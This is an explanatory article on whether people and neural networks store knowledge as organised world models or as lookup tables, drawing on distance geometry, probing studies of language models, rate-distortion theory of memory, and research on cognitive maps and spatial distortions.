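# Organised world model or lookup table: how people and neural networks hold what they know

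## What separates an organised model of the world from a lookup table?

People answer questions about places, events and the rules of games from memories that hold far less than they have seen and heard. Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also take in far more text during training than they have room to keep. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about the form such a memory takes. It could be a *world model*, an internal representation whose parts correspond to parts of some domain and which the system uses to work out answers about that domain. It could also be a *lookup table*, a store of separate question-and-answer pairs in which no entry helps answer any other question. Researchers also disagree about whether a system that has lost most of the detail can still count as understanding its subject.

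### A thousand cities

Take 1,000 cities on a flat map. They form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, so a table of the distances between them has 499,500 entries. Two numbers per city, x for how far east it lies and y for how far north, come to only 2,000 numbers, and one formula turns them into any distance in the table:

distance = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

Adding a new city to the table requires measuring its distance to each of the 1,000 existing cities. With coordinates, three measurements are enough to locate it, provided that the three existing cities do not lie on one line (two measurements would leave two possible locations). The formula then gives the other 997 distances, which nobody has measured or written down.

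This works because distances constrain one another. The squared distance between cities at positions p and q expands to |p|² + |q|² − 2p·q. *Generative inpainting of incomplete Euclidean distance matrices of trajectories* (2024) explains that, as a result, the rank of the whole table of squared distances cannot exceed the number of dimensions plus two. The rank is the number of rows that are not just combinations of other rows. For a flat map it is at most four, however many cities the table covers. *Survey* (2020), an overview of data reduction, recounts that Young and Householder showed in 1938 how to recover the coordinates from the distances alone. The recovered map may be shifted, turned or mirrored, because none of these changes alters the distances.

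Birthdays, by contrast, have no pattern to learn, so knowing 999 people's birthdays doesn't help predict the thousandth person's. Picking one day out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits (yes-or-no choices), so any system that gets a thousand birthdays right needs roughly 8,500 bits to store them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as its example of such arbitrary facts and derives a lower bound on the errors a model will make on them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a language model trained only on that text should give false dates for at least 20% of the birthdays. The bound assumes that the model fits the statistics of its text well, so it doesn't apply to one that always replies "I don't know".

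When facts have no structure, a lookup table is the best any system can manage, so finding one in a brain or a network doesn't show a flaw. The interesting cases are domains like the cities, where a table would work but a model would do more.

### Organised and exact are separate questions

A table is not necessarily more precise than a model. If every distance in the table is rounded to the nearest 100 km, the table loses detail but is still a table. A model that stores the coordinates of places in a flat country to the millimetre loses almost nothing.

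Most real maps lie somewhere in between. *Euclidean Distance Matrices* (2015) rebuilds a rough map of Switzerland from train travel times, although these are a poor measure of distance. *Multidimensional Scaling on Metric Measure Spaces* (2019) uses the road distances among ten US cities. Because roads bend, no arrangement of points on a flat sheet reproduces those distances exactly, so the method finds the arrangement that distorts them least. Both maps are organised despite being wrong in detail, so missing detail alone doesn't show whether a system has a model.

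The pattern of the errors is more informative. Each entry in the rounded table has its own error. If a detour has two legs of 140 km, each is rounded to 100 km, while the direct trip of 260 km is rounded to 300 km. The detour is then shorter than the direct trip, which is impossible on any map. If a coordinate store puts one city 50 km too far north, most of that city's 999 distances change together, and the wrong answers still fit a possible country.

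There is also a large middle ground, where a system holds rules such as "two Dutch cities are less than 300 km apart" or "anything in Europe is about 16,000 km from Sydney". Researchers call this a *bag of heuristics*, meaning many narrow rules that are each right in some cases and together give good answers without one unified model. Mitchell retells a well-known example from medical imaging in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. A network that classified photographs of skin lesions had learned the rule that a ruler in the picture means cancer, because the malignant lesions in its training photographs more often had a ruler beside them. The rule would fail outside those photographs.

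In September 2025 Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* reported that today's generative systems appear to learn bags of heuristics and no coherent model, a verdict that now looks too general. Its main example was a network that gave nearly perfect driving directions in Manhattan until researchers blocked 1% of the streets. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the internals of several networks trained on Manhattan taxi routes. In the large network trained on random wanderings, the current intersection could be identified with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. In two networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, that share was below 20%. The city was the same for all of them, so the choice of routes seems to have mattered a great deal.

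### Craik's small-scale model

The idea that a mind contains a model is older than today's computers. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) asked what sort of mechanism could predict events, and broke prediction into three steps. The mechanism translates outside events into symbols, derives other symbols from them, and translates the result back into events. An engineer who designs a bridge on paper uses all three steps to learn whether it will bear a train without sending one over it.

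Craik considered any physical system a model if it had a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, whether or not it looked like that process. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that adds up oscillations of different frequencies. It looks nothing like the sea, but the sum rises and falls as the water does. A list of coordinates also qualifies as a model of a country, because the differences between its numbers correspond to distances on the ground.

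Craik argued that an organism that carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives and react to dangers before they arrive. He offered this as a hypothesis and called the evidence from anatomy and electrophysiology scanty. He also expected models to be imperfect, because any working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere, since it differs from the thing it imitates.

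### The parts of a neural network

We need three terms to discuss how a neural network might hold a small-scale model. A network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards, so anything the network has learned must be stored in them. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. An *embedding* is the list of numbers it uses to represent a word or item. We can treat this list as a position in space, so a city's x and y coordinates would make an embedding of length two. The largest Manhattan networks use embeddings of length 1,600.

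Language models learn by *next-token prediction*. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Networks aren't explicitly trained to build a map or model of the world, so if a network has one, it formed because it helped with prediction.

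Researchers look for an organised world model by training a *probe*, a small separate model that reads some property, such as a location, from a network's activations. The network's own weights stay frozen during this training. In the recorded lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) explains that the probe must be very simple, in his case a single linear map, because a powerful probe might compute the property itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. An *intervention* is a stronger test, in which researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as the supposed world model predicts.

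Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, ran something very close to the cities example on real networks, using 5,075 actual cities. The networks received only code names for the cities and the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities or whether two lines between cities cross. For most kinds of question, a linear probe could afterwards read the cities' coordinates from the activations, although the networks had never received them.

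Then Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, which he called Atlantis, to a network already trained on all seven of his tasks. After further training on distances, the network could use the new cities only for distances, whereas training on angles carried over to all the tasks. If the network stored cities as plain coordinates, learning where Atlantis lies from distances should have let it answer every other question about Atlantis too. The network had a readable map, but it did not always add new cities to it.

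### What Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require

Results of this kind call for a stricter account of what counts as having a model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer one that experimenters can check. They look inside the network and leave its test scores aside. Their reason is that one could write a program that predicts every next position in tic-tac-toe perfectly from a table of move sequences, and it would be odd to say that the program has a model of the game. (The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds whole conversations in this way.)

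The set-up has a world W, some process of observation α that turns the world into an input X, and a network that turns X into an output Y. Cut the network in the middle. Its first half, f₁, takes the input to activations Z, and its second half, f₂, takes Z to the output. A world model M is then a simplified description of the world for which two functions exist: φ₁, which gives the description directly from the world, and g, which reads it from the activations. The two routes must agree:

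φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

In their illustration, W is a living room, X is the camera image from a robot vacuum cleaner, Y is the commands to the robot's motors, and M is the robot's place on a floor plan. The equation holds if the activations yield the same place on the plan as a person would mark using a tape measure.

The equation alone rules out almost nothing, because one can choose any g and call its output M. The definition therefore also requires both functions to be *simple*, meaning that they belong to a class chosen in advance. For g this usually means linear, as with a probe, while for φ₁ it may mean only that a person can understand the description. This requirement excludes descriptions contrived to fit, and cases where the structure in M comes entirely from a complicated g.

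A model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it straight from the input. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear layout of countries and capitals, before any network processes them. Gurnee and Tegmark found in 2023 that a probe could read the location of places from a language model's activations, but that alone did not show that the network had done more than pass on what was in the text.

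Li and colleagues call a model *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output either. For example, a network trained to label reviews as positive or negative must represent that distinction somewhere, so finding it inside the network is unsurprising.

The conditions so far don't require the network to use the model. Half of the activations could hold a perfect map while later layers use only the other half. The *causal* condition excludes such unused maps by requiring M to determine some varying aspect of the output, which interventions can test. In a classic example from 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether the writer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when they fixed this neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

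That neuron does not determine which letter comes next, so it is not a *causally complete* model, one that determines the entire output. Li and colleagues think completeness is possible for small artificial tasks such as clock arithmetic but unlikely for anything like ChatGPT. For general-purpose systems, they expect only *local* models, which hold in only some situations.

Real networks satisfy all these equations approximately at best, as the paper acknowledges. It concludes that an approximate match is evidence for a model that explains part of the network's behaviour, and that heuristics may explain the rest. Its example is Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of a board game, which seems to combine the two.

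### Stricter and looser definitions

Li and colleagues deliberately use an undemanding definition, in which a world model has to represent how things are but need not predict what happens next. Others think prediction is the purpose of a world model. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) defines the core of a world model as the step from a current state and an action to the resulting state, where a *state* is the full situation at a moment. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires more, including beliefs about parts of the situation that the system cannot observe and a way to revise them as observations come in. Mitchell wants models that are compressed, can be run as simulations, and capture causes. The 2,000 coordinates are not a world model by any of these stricter standards, because they do not represent how anything changes.

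In *muddles about models*, Marcus denies that Gurnee and Tegmark found a map. Their probe put dozens of cities far out in the Atlantic, and he argues that a correlation between where cities are and what people write about them "is no substitute for a map". The misplaced cities are the weaker objection, since a poor map is still organised. Only interventions can answer the stronger objection about correlation.

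Beckmann and colleagues, drawing on philosophers, require that the parts of a representation be related to each other as the parts of the world are, and that the system use that match. These requirements are close to requiring a model that is simple and causal in Li and colleagues' sense. Beckmann and colleagues also prefer asking about several capacities to asking whether a network has a world model, because a network may have a good street map but lose track of its position on it.

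Andreas treats the difference as one of degree and ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. A lookup table holds only the answers someone has entered. A printed map of the solar system can be used to answer many questions whose answers nobody wrote down, such as how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury. An orrery, a clockwork model of the planets with a crank, also shows when they will next line up, but it cannot show what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places, because its orbits are fixed. That requires a full simulation of the physics. In 2024 he placed language models somewhere between the map and the orrery, perhaps higher when they could use tools or write out intermediate steps.

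## Do people store what they experience, or a compressed version of it?

The evidence suggests that people keep a compressed version of what they experience, plus a few details they could not have filled in from general knowledge. To judge that evidence, we need to know which details are best dropped when memory is limited. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked this out in 1959 in his *rate-distortion theory*.

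### The price of a bit

*Lossy compression* means storing something in less space by giving up exact recovery of the original. The *rate*, R, is the number of bits used to store a memory. The *distortion*, D, is the average severity of the errors in the reconstruction. Each rate sets a lower limit on the distortion that any storage method can achieve.

Suppose a nurse wants to remember her patients' resting pulse. Across patients it follows a bell curve with an average of 70 beats a minute and a standard deviation, σ, of 10. If the cost of an error is its square, the lowest possible distortion is

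D(R) = σ² × 2^(−2R)

The square root of D is the typical error in beats per minute. With no bits, the nurse can only answer 70 for everybody, and her typical error is 10. One bit per patient brings it down to 5, and two bits to 2.5. Each further bit halves the error, but no finite number of bits removes it.

A memory reaches these figures only by encoding many patients together. With one bit for a single patient, the nurse can record whether the pulse is above or below average. Her best answer is then about 78 if it was above and 62 if it was below, and her typical error is about 6.

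Now suppose that she also wants to remember blood pressure, which varies just as much and has nothing to do with pulse. She has two bits per patient for both, and a squared error in blood pressure costs 16 times as much as one in pulse. Her total cost is

16 × 100 × 2^(−2R₁) + 100 × 2^(−2R₂)

where R₁ is the number of bits for blood pressure, R₂ the number for pulse, and R₁ + R₂ = 2.

| Bits for blood pressure | Bits for pulse | Cost from blood pressure | Cost from pulse | Total |
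|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| 1 | 1 | 400 | 25 | 425 |
| 0 | 2 | 1,600 | 6.25 | 1,606.25 |

The nurse does best to use both bits for blood pressure. The first bit reduces the error by 1,200 and the second by 300, whereas one bit used for pulse would reduce it by only 75. If she had a third bit, she should split it evenly between the two measurements. With no bits left for pulse, she answers questions about a patient's pulse with the average, which sounds like a memory of that patient but contains no information about them.

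She could do better if fast pulses usually went with high blood pressure. She could then guess the pulse from the blood pressure she remembers, without using any bits to store the pulse. Psychologists call this general knowledge of how things usually go a *schema*, and people use it to fill gaps in particular memories.

People seem to give more of their memory capacity to items where errors matter more. *Rate-distortion theory of neural coding and its implications for working memory* (2023) models tasks in which people see several items, such as coloured shapes, and have to reproduce one of them moments later. The model weights errors on each item by the probability that the experimenter will ask about it. An item that a cue marks as likely to be tested therefore gets more capacity, and people do recall cued items more precisely. They also recall each item less precisely when there are more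 of them, as expected if the items share a fixed capacity.

### Stories, word lists and chessboards

Long before anyone applied this mathematics to memory, the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described errors that fit it. In *Remembering* (1932), he had English readers read a Native American tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and retell it after various delays. Their versions were shorter, and they replaced unfamiliar details with familiar ones, such as canoes with boats. Bartlett illustrated these changes with examples but didn't report statistics.

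Roediger and McDermott measured a simpler kind of error in *Creating False Memories* (1995). Students heard lists of 12 words, all associated with a word that was not on the list. One list included "bed", "rest" and "awake", but not "sleep". When the students wrote down what they remembered straight afterwards, they included the missing word 40% of the time, and 55% of the time in a second experiment with a larger set of lists. Psychologists call the missing word the *lure*. A student who produces it has kept the *gist*, the general meaning of the list, but lost track of which words were on the list.

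Knowledge of chess helps people remember chess positions accurately. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds and asked them to rebuild the board. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly and the beginner about four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared. But when Gobet and Simon pooled many later experiments in 1996, they found that stronger players keep a small advantage even on random boards, probably because a few familiar groups of pieces turn up there by chance.

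Chase and Simon explained this by proposing that masters have learned a great many such groupings, or *chunks*. A stock of chunks is closer to a lookup table or a bag of heuristics than to a world model. Chess recall therefore shows that knowledge of a domain affects memory for it, but it doesn't show what form that knowledge takes.

### Gist as a result of compression

In *Optimal forgetting*, Nagy, Török and Orbán (2020) tried to derive all of these errors from rate-distortion theory. An obvious objection is that ordinary compression makes quite different errors. A heavily compressed JPEG photograph breaks up into square blocks, but people don't remember faces as blocks. Nagy and colleagues reply that image formats exploit only simple regularities in pictures, whereas the brain has a *generative model*, which captures how hidden causes produce what we see and hear. They propose that people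 store only the values of these hidden causes, called *latent variables*, and recall an event by generating a likely experience from them.

They tested the idea with *beta-variational autoencoders*. These are networks in two halves: an encoder that turns an input into a few latent variables and a decoder that rebuilds the input from them. Training minimises, approximately,

D + βR

where β is the price of a bit. A high β produces brief, vague memories, and a β near zero produces nearly exact ones.

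Nagy and colleagues trained networks on chess positions from online games. The least skilled network saw 0.1% of about 250,000 positions and the most skilled saw 90%, and none received the rules. With more training, the networks rebuilt game positions more accurately. They improved much less on random boards, where human players also show a small gain. The theory also implies that a crowded board can take fewer bits to store than a nearly empty one, because early in a game most pieces still stand where they started and a description needs to cover only the few that have moved.

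A network was trained on 40-word samples from Wikipedia, with word order ignored. When given the word lists, it produced the lure about as often as the words on the list, because its latent variables work roughly as topics. Storing a list of musical words as "music, mostly" takes few bits, but decoding that topic also generates the word "music", even if it wasn't on the list. The topics that caused these false memories also helped the network recall related words more accurately than random ones.

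A third network dealt with drawings. In a classic experiment by Carmichael and colleagues, people saw ambiguous sketches, such as two circles joined by a line, and later redrew them from memory. Their drawings looked more like eyeglasses if they had heard "eyeglasses" and more like a dumbbell if they had heard "dumbbell". Nagy and colleagues trained networks on 75,000 sketches of each object. Given the same ambiguous sketch, the networks changed the length of the connecting line to suit the label.

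If older memories are less likely to be useful, it makes sense to store them in fewer bits, so the team modelled forgetting by raising β. As β rose, the network recalled fewer of the listed words. It produced the lure more often at first, then less often as it lost even the topic. People show a similar pattern. Toglia and colleagues tested recall immediately, after one week and after three weeks. Recall of the listed words fell sharply, while false recall of the lures hardly changed. In a study by Seamon and colleagues, people had almost stopped recalling the lures as well after two months.

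### What a shortage of bits does to an organised memory

Nagy and colleagues compared what networks and people recall. D'Amato, Lancia and Pezzulo (2025), in *The geometry of efficient codes*, examined how the layout of networks' latent variables changes as capacity falls. Each of their 200,000 training images showed one vertical corridor in the upper half and one in the lower half, and each corridor could be in any of 13 positions. Telling the 169 possible combinations apart takes about 7.4 bits. The researchers limited their networks to capacities between roughly 0.4 and 14 bits.

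At the highest capacity, the network arranged the images in a square, with the upper corridor's position along one side and the lower corridor's along the other. No one had specified that the images varied in these two ways. At the lowest capacity, the memory kept this square organisation but lost most of its detail. The images bunched up at the four corners, so the latent variables distinguished little more than left from right.

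How often an image type appeared in training also affected what the network stored. In one training set, images with the lower corridor on the left or in the middle were ten times as common as images with it on the right. At the lowest capacity, when the network was shown a lower corridor on the right, it drew one on the left, just as the nurse answers with an average pulse. When D'Amato and colleagues trained networks to classify the images as well as rebuild them, the layout of the networks' internal representations shifted to suit the classification, and the networks rebuilt the images less accurately at any given capacity.

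People can remember a strange event for years even if it happened only once and fits none of their schemas. A model of memory that ignores whatever is rare therefore describes people poorly.

### A store of episodes that trains a model

*A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (Spens and Burgess, 2024) accounts for this with two memory systems that work together. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that people need to form new memories of events, records an event after a single exposure. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and picks up what many events have in common.

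In Spens and Burgess's simulation, a *modern Hopfield network* stands for the hippocampus and stores 10,000 pictures of simple objects in coloured rooms. Given part of a picture, it returns the closest stored one. They then feed it random noise, which makes it return stored pictures at random. This imitates *replay*, in which the resting hippocampus repeats earlier patterns of activity. They use 10,000 replayed pictures to train a variational autoencoder, which stands for the neocortex and learns to rebuild the pictures by itself.

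The Hopfield network is close to a lookup table, because storing one picture doesn't help it with any other. The autoencoder can use the difference between two pictures to change a third. Spens and Burgess subtracted one picture's latent variables from another's and added the difference to those of a third. When they decoded the result, they got a picture in which, for instance, a cylinder had become a cube and red had become blue. The change followed from how the latent variables were organised, without the network ever having stored a rule for it.

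Compression distorts what is stored. When the autoencoder rebuilt a set of handwritten digits, examples of the same digit looked more alike than they had in the originals. Pictures taken from unusually close or far away came out looking as if they had been taken from a more typical distance. People's memories shift in the same way in some experiments, though psychologists dispute when this happens.

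In a fuller version of the model, the hippocampus stores the latent variables plus whatever the generative network predicted badly, rather than whole pictures. Someone who meets an unfamiliar animal in a forest would store the forest as a concept and the animal in detail. When Spens and Burgess raised the prediction error required for storing a detail, the hippocampus stored less and recall became more stereotyped. This version can also produce false memories immediately, before any replay. In a simulation of the word lists, longer lists made the model more likely to recall the lure, as they do in people.

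Evidence from brain damage supports the division into two stores. Patients with a damaged hippocampus often describe distant events better than recent ones, whereas patients with semantic dementia, which erodes general knowledge, lose memories of distant events more than recent ones. The model accounts for both patterns because in it recent memories depend on the hippocampus and old ones on the generative network. One of the model's main attractions is that it saves space in the hippocampus, but Spens and Burgess did not simulate any limit on that space or any decay of what it holds.

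### Bartlett's story, retold by a language model

The 2024 model handled still pictures and unordered words, but most of what people remember unfolds over time. In *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, Spens and Burgess (2026) extended the idea to stories. Mistral 7B, a small language model, represents the neocortex. The simulated hippocampus stores each of 500 short stories as a *gist vector*, a list of numbers that takes up the space of a single token in the language model's input. It also stores the phrases that the language model predicts least well from the gist.

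In one story, a girl visits an aquarium. The hippocampus keeps the gist and one surprising detail, that she napped on the way. Mistral rebuilds the story from these roughly correctly, but adds that her favourite part was the shark tank, which the original never mentions. Across the 500 stories, storing the gist plus details took less space than storing the full text and gave more accurate recall than storing the gist alone.

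To simulate long-term memory, Spens and Burgess trained Mistral on its own reconstructions, so its lasting memory approximates reconstructions that were already approximate. Mistral still learned facts from this training. Asked why a character named Jane was late on her first day at work, it guessed traffic before the training but afterwards correctly answered that she had overslept.

They also ran a version of Bartlett's experiment in which they controlled what the rememberer already knew. They trained each of several copies of Mistral on 1,000 Wikipedia articles about one topic (health, sport, politics, nature or the universe), and then on "The War of the Ghosts". When the health copy retold the story, a doctor bandaged the wounded man, and when the sport copy retold it, the men played football. Bartlett could only infer that his readers' background had shaped their errors, but these copies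 differed only in background. They compare their results with Bergman and Roediger's replication of Bartlett, in which the share of recalled statements with major distortions rose with the delay. The results match in general pattern, but nobody has yet shown that the simulation predicts which statements a person will distort.

Spens and Burgess also trained a smaller language model, GPT-2, on walks through 100,000 three-by-three grids of places. The places had new random two-letter names in each grid, so a lookup table of names from old grids was no help in a new one. The network still learned, for example, that going east and then west leads back to the start.

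They then gave the simulated hippocampus separate walks through a new grid. One led from "ab" east to "cd" and south to "ef", and another led from "ef" west to "gh". Neither walk includes the step north from "gh", but together they imply that it leads to "ab". The hippocampus and GPT-2 each did worse on such questions alone than the two did together. The table-like hippocampus supplied the particular facts, and GPT-2, which had learned how grids work, used them to infer the answer.

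The simulated neocortex forgets old stories faster than people do. Its old gists may also gradually lose their meaning, as they may in real brains, because only the network that produced a gist vector can decode it properly and learning keeps changing the network.

### Telling similar pictures apart

In the preprint *A compressed code for memory discrimination*, Zhou, Noh and colleagues (2025) argue that discarding what two pictures share can make their differences easier to see. If compression blurs memories, it should instead make similar things harder to tell apart. The usual view is that the brain avoids this confusion by expansion, spreading similar inputs over more neurons so that their patterns overlap less.

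Zhou and colleagues reanalysed data from a standard test in which people judge whether each of 128 everyday objects, shown in pictures, belongs indoors or outdoors. People then take a surprise test in which they label each of 192 pictures as old, new or similar to one they saw. For every pair of similar pictures, Zhou and colleagues used neural networks to estimate *lossiness*, the amount of information lost in compressing one picture into the other. People found pairs with greater lossiness easier to tell apart. The correlations were 0.25 to 0.40 for networks that captured visual features and 0.09 to 0.19 for those that captured meaning.

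Too much compression could also make memory less accurate. In tests of 78 students, some held a week after they had seen the pictures, the pictures that lost the most information per unit of distortion produced more false recognitions.

Brain scans of 48 people were consistent with this. In two visual areas and two parts of the hippocampus, activity varied along fewer dimensions when people answered correctly than when they were fooled. People with a larger reduction did better on the test, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.44 in size. Two areas that handle touch and movement, included for comparison, showed no such link.

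The behavioural result is weaker than it looks because it may largely restate that less similar pictures are easier to tell apart. Zhou and colleagues calculated lossiness from the distance between the two pictures inside a network. They raise this objection and reply that compression describes a process and yields new predictions, which a measure of similarity does not. The brain scans don't depend on that measure, but they can't show that compression caused the better memory. The earlier work on gist also faces a problem, because lossiness from beta-variational autoencoders, the kind of network that Nagy and colleagues used, did not predict which pairs were easy to tell apart.

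### Who decides what an error costs?

Rate-distortion theory starts from a given cost of errors and does not provide one. This leaves a theorist a great deal of freedom. In the equations that Jakob and colleagues use, an optimal memory of an original x produces the answer y with probability

Q(y|x) ∝ Q(y) × exp(−β × d(x, y))

where Q(y) is how often that answer comes up overall and d(x, y) is the cost of giving it when x was true. The same equation works backwards. Take anyone's errors, however odd, and define the cost as

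d(x, y) = −(1/β) × log(Q(y|x) / Q(y))

If a researcher noticed that a nurse never remembers pulses, they could decide that pulses don't matter to her and call her memory optimal. If she had forgotten blood pressures instead, they could have decided that those don't matter. Calling human memory optimal is therefore meaningless unless the researcher decided how much each kind of error matters before anyone looked at the errors.

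Jakob and colleagues come closest to meeting this demand. They assumed a simple cost for errors in colour or angle, fitted their model to one experiment, and applied it to others without refitting it. The model reproduced some effects that a convenient choice of cost would not produce by itself. For example, people remember better when the pauses between trials are longer, and memory can even be better after a longer wait before the question if those pauses are longer too. But these experiments tested memory for colours and angles over a few seconds, and there is no agreed cost for errors in remembering a folk tale.

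For Nagy and colleagues, an error matters if it changes the generative model's latent variables. This is less arbitrary than choosing by hand how much each error matters, but the results depend on which network they train and what data they train it on. Their network trained on Wikipedia strongly associated "chair" with "organization", which fits an encyclopedia better than it fits the word lists in the experiments.

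Their theory also doesn't predict when people forget. Nagy and colleagues chose the β for immediate recall to match the original experiment, and they acknowledge that only measurements can link later delays to particular values of β. The theory does predict that people forget the words before the topic. Even for this prediction, they had to train a separate network from scratch for each level of compression, whereas a person can't go back to the original event and has to compress whatever is left in memory. The theory also doesn't explain, without further assumptions, why it matters how deeply people think about the words while studying them.

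Rare events show most clearly how much depends on the way memory errors are penalised. D'Amato and colleagues' networks drop rare events when capacity is short, while the hippocampus in Spens and Burgess's model keeps whatever is unexpected. Either policy can be optimal, depending on the penalty for forgetting a surprise. Nagy and colleagues give an independent reason to set that penalty high. A learner who doesn't yet know which features of the world matter needs to be able to reconstruct experiences in detail, in case a detail that seemed unimportant turns out to matter.

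Spens and Burgess suggest that people should be most likely to forget moderately surprising details, because they can fill in ordinary details from a schema and the hippocampus keeps the very strange ones. They have not yet tested this prediction against human data.

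## How complete and consistent are the models people carry?

People can work out routes and relationships they have never experienced, but the knowledge they use is patchy and often contradicts itself. Most of the evidence comes from navigation, where researchers know the true layout of a place and can measure how far a person's answers depart from it.

### More than stored routes

In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists thought that a rat learns a maze as a chain of habits, each a response to what it senses at one point. The American psychologist Edward Tolman argued in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948) that rats learn something more like a map. A textbook on UCF Pressbooks describes part of his evidence, called *latent learning*. Some rats explored a maze for ten sessions without finding food, while others found food at the end every time. When the experimenters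 then put out food for the first group, they soon reached it as quickly as the others. These rats had learned the maze without a reward, but they may have stored a list of turns rather than a map, and used that list once they had a reason to.

Another experiment tested for a map more directly. Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked it and opened a fan of new ones. According to the New Orleans radio station WWNO (2013), rats that had learned only which actions led to food should pick a path close to the old one, such as number 9 or 10, while rats with a map should pick one that pointed towards the food, such as number 6. Path 6 was the most popular, though only about 36% of the rats took it. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022) recounts that the result seemed to refute the chain-of-habits theory. But there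 was a lamp near the food, and rats that headed for the light would have needed no map.

Tolman's paper is famous for breaking with behaviourism, the school behind the chain-of-habits theory. Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that Tolman was instead continuing a dispute among behaviourists. Tolman expected maps to vary in quality, and he distinguished narrow maps, which cover little more than a single route, from broad ones, which still help when the animal starts somewhere else.

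In *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, Chrastil and Warren (2014) recorded every path their participants walked, so they could check whether people were relying on stored routes. Thirty-two people explored a virtual hedge maze for ten minutes and then had to walk from one object to another by the shortest route, sometimes with a barrier in the way. They reached the right object in 53% of trials without a barrier and 60% of trials with one, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. Of the successful routes, 63% were new to the walker when the way was clear and 90% when it was blocked, and people could not have recalled these new routes from a store of past ones.

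An earlier study in the same maze also showed the limits of this knowledge. Chrastil and Warren asked people to walk in a straight line to an object they could not see. The average error was around 70°, compared with 90° for guessing, and only 12% of people had errors as small as about 20°.

Chrastil and Warren concluded that people mostly learn a *labelled graph*. A graph is a network of places and the paths that connect them, like a metro map. A labelled graph also includes rough path lengths and rough angles at junctions. These labels can be inconsistent with each other, unlike distances calculated from a list of coordinates. For example, three paths that form a triangle could be labelled 3, 4 and 9 metres, although no triangle on flat ground has such sides.

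### A graph that nobody noticed

Garvert, Dolan and Behrens (2017), in *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex*, looked for a graph in the brain, using everyday objects instead of places. They showed 23 people long series of pictures of 12 objects. They had secretly arranged the objects on a graph, and each picture showed a neighbour of the previous object. The participants only had to press a button to indicate which way round each object was.

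The next day, the participants lay in a brain scanner and saw seven of the objects in random order. The method relies on *adaptation*, the tendency of brain cells to respond less when they have just responded to something similar. In the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, the response to an object grew with the number of links on the graph between it and the previous object. From these responses alone, the researchers could draw a layout of the objects whose distances correlated at 0.65 with distances on the graph. No participant had noticed any order in the pictures.

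Counting links was not the best way to predict the responses. A measure called *communicability* did better. It counts every route from one object to another and gives longer routes less weight. For two different objects, it is the matching entry in

A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

where A is the table of direct links and each entry in Aⁿ is the number of routes with n steps. If two objects have one neighbour in common, their two-step routes add 1/2 to the score. If they have three neighbours in common, these routes add 3/2, so the objects count as closer, even though they are two links apart in both cases. Straight-line distances on a flat map did not explain the effect. In a separate group of 26 people, communicability also predicted how quickly they pressed the button.

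The code in these results reflects the whole graph, but it could have come from simple associations. Someone who has learned that a cup predicts a key, and that a key predicts a shoe, may half expect a shoe after a cup without having any overall layout in mind. A similar question arises for neural networks that memorise graphs link by link. The brain scans are also like a probe without an intervention, in that they reveal information about the graph, but participants never had to use it to answer a question, and its only known effect on their behaviour was on speed.

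Garvert and colleagues found no clear sign of the map outside the hippocampus and its surroundings. Baram, Nili and colleagues have since reported one at the front of the brain that emerges with consolidation, the process that stabilises memories after learning (*An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex*, 2026).

### Why people put Reno east of San Diego

Reno, Nevada, lies more than two degrees of longitude west of San Diego, California. In *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations* (1978), Stevens and Coupe asked people in San Diego to mark the direction to Reno. Participants typically placed it to the north-east. Stevens and Coupe explained that people store locations in a hierarchy. They remember that San Diego is in California, that Reno is in Nevada and that Nevada is east of California, and they infer that Reno is east of San Diego. The inference fails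 because California slants, so its southern end reaches further east than Reno.

They tested this explanation with invented maps, so they could control where the borders ran. People made more mistakes about the relative position of two towns when it conflicted with the relative position of the towns' regions.

This kind of hierarchy saves a lot of space. One fact about two states replaces separate facts about every pair of their cities, and it usually gives the right answer. The Reno error is therefore a sign of organised knowledge. Someone with a table of separate facts might not know where Reno is, but would have no reason to get it wrong in this direction.

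Such a store can still lack *coherence*, the property that answers reached by different routes could all be true together. Someone may know that the Californian coast runs south-east and that Reno is near the bend in California's eastern border. From these facts they could work out that Reno is west of San Diego. But knowing that Nevada is east of California, they could also conclude that Reno is east of San Diego. They may never notice the conflict unless someone prompts them to work out the answer both ways.

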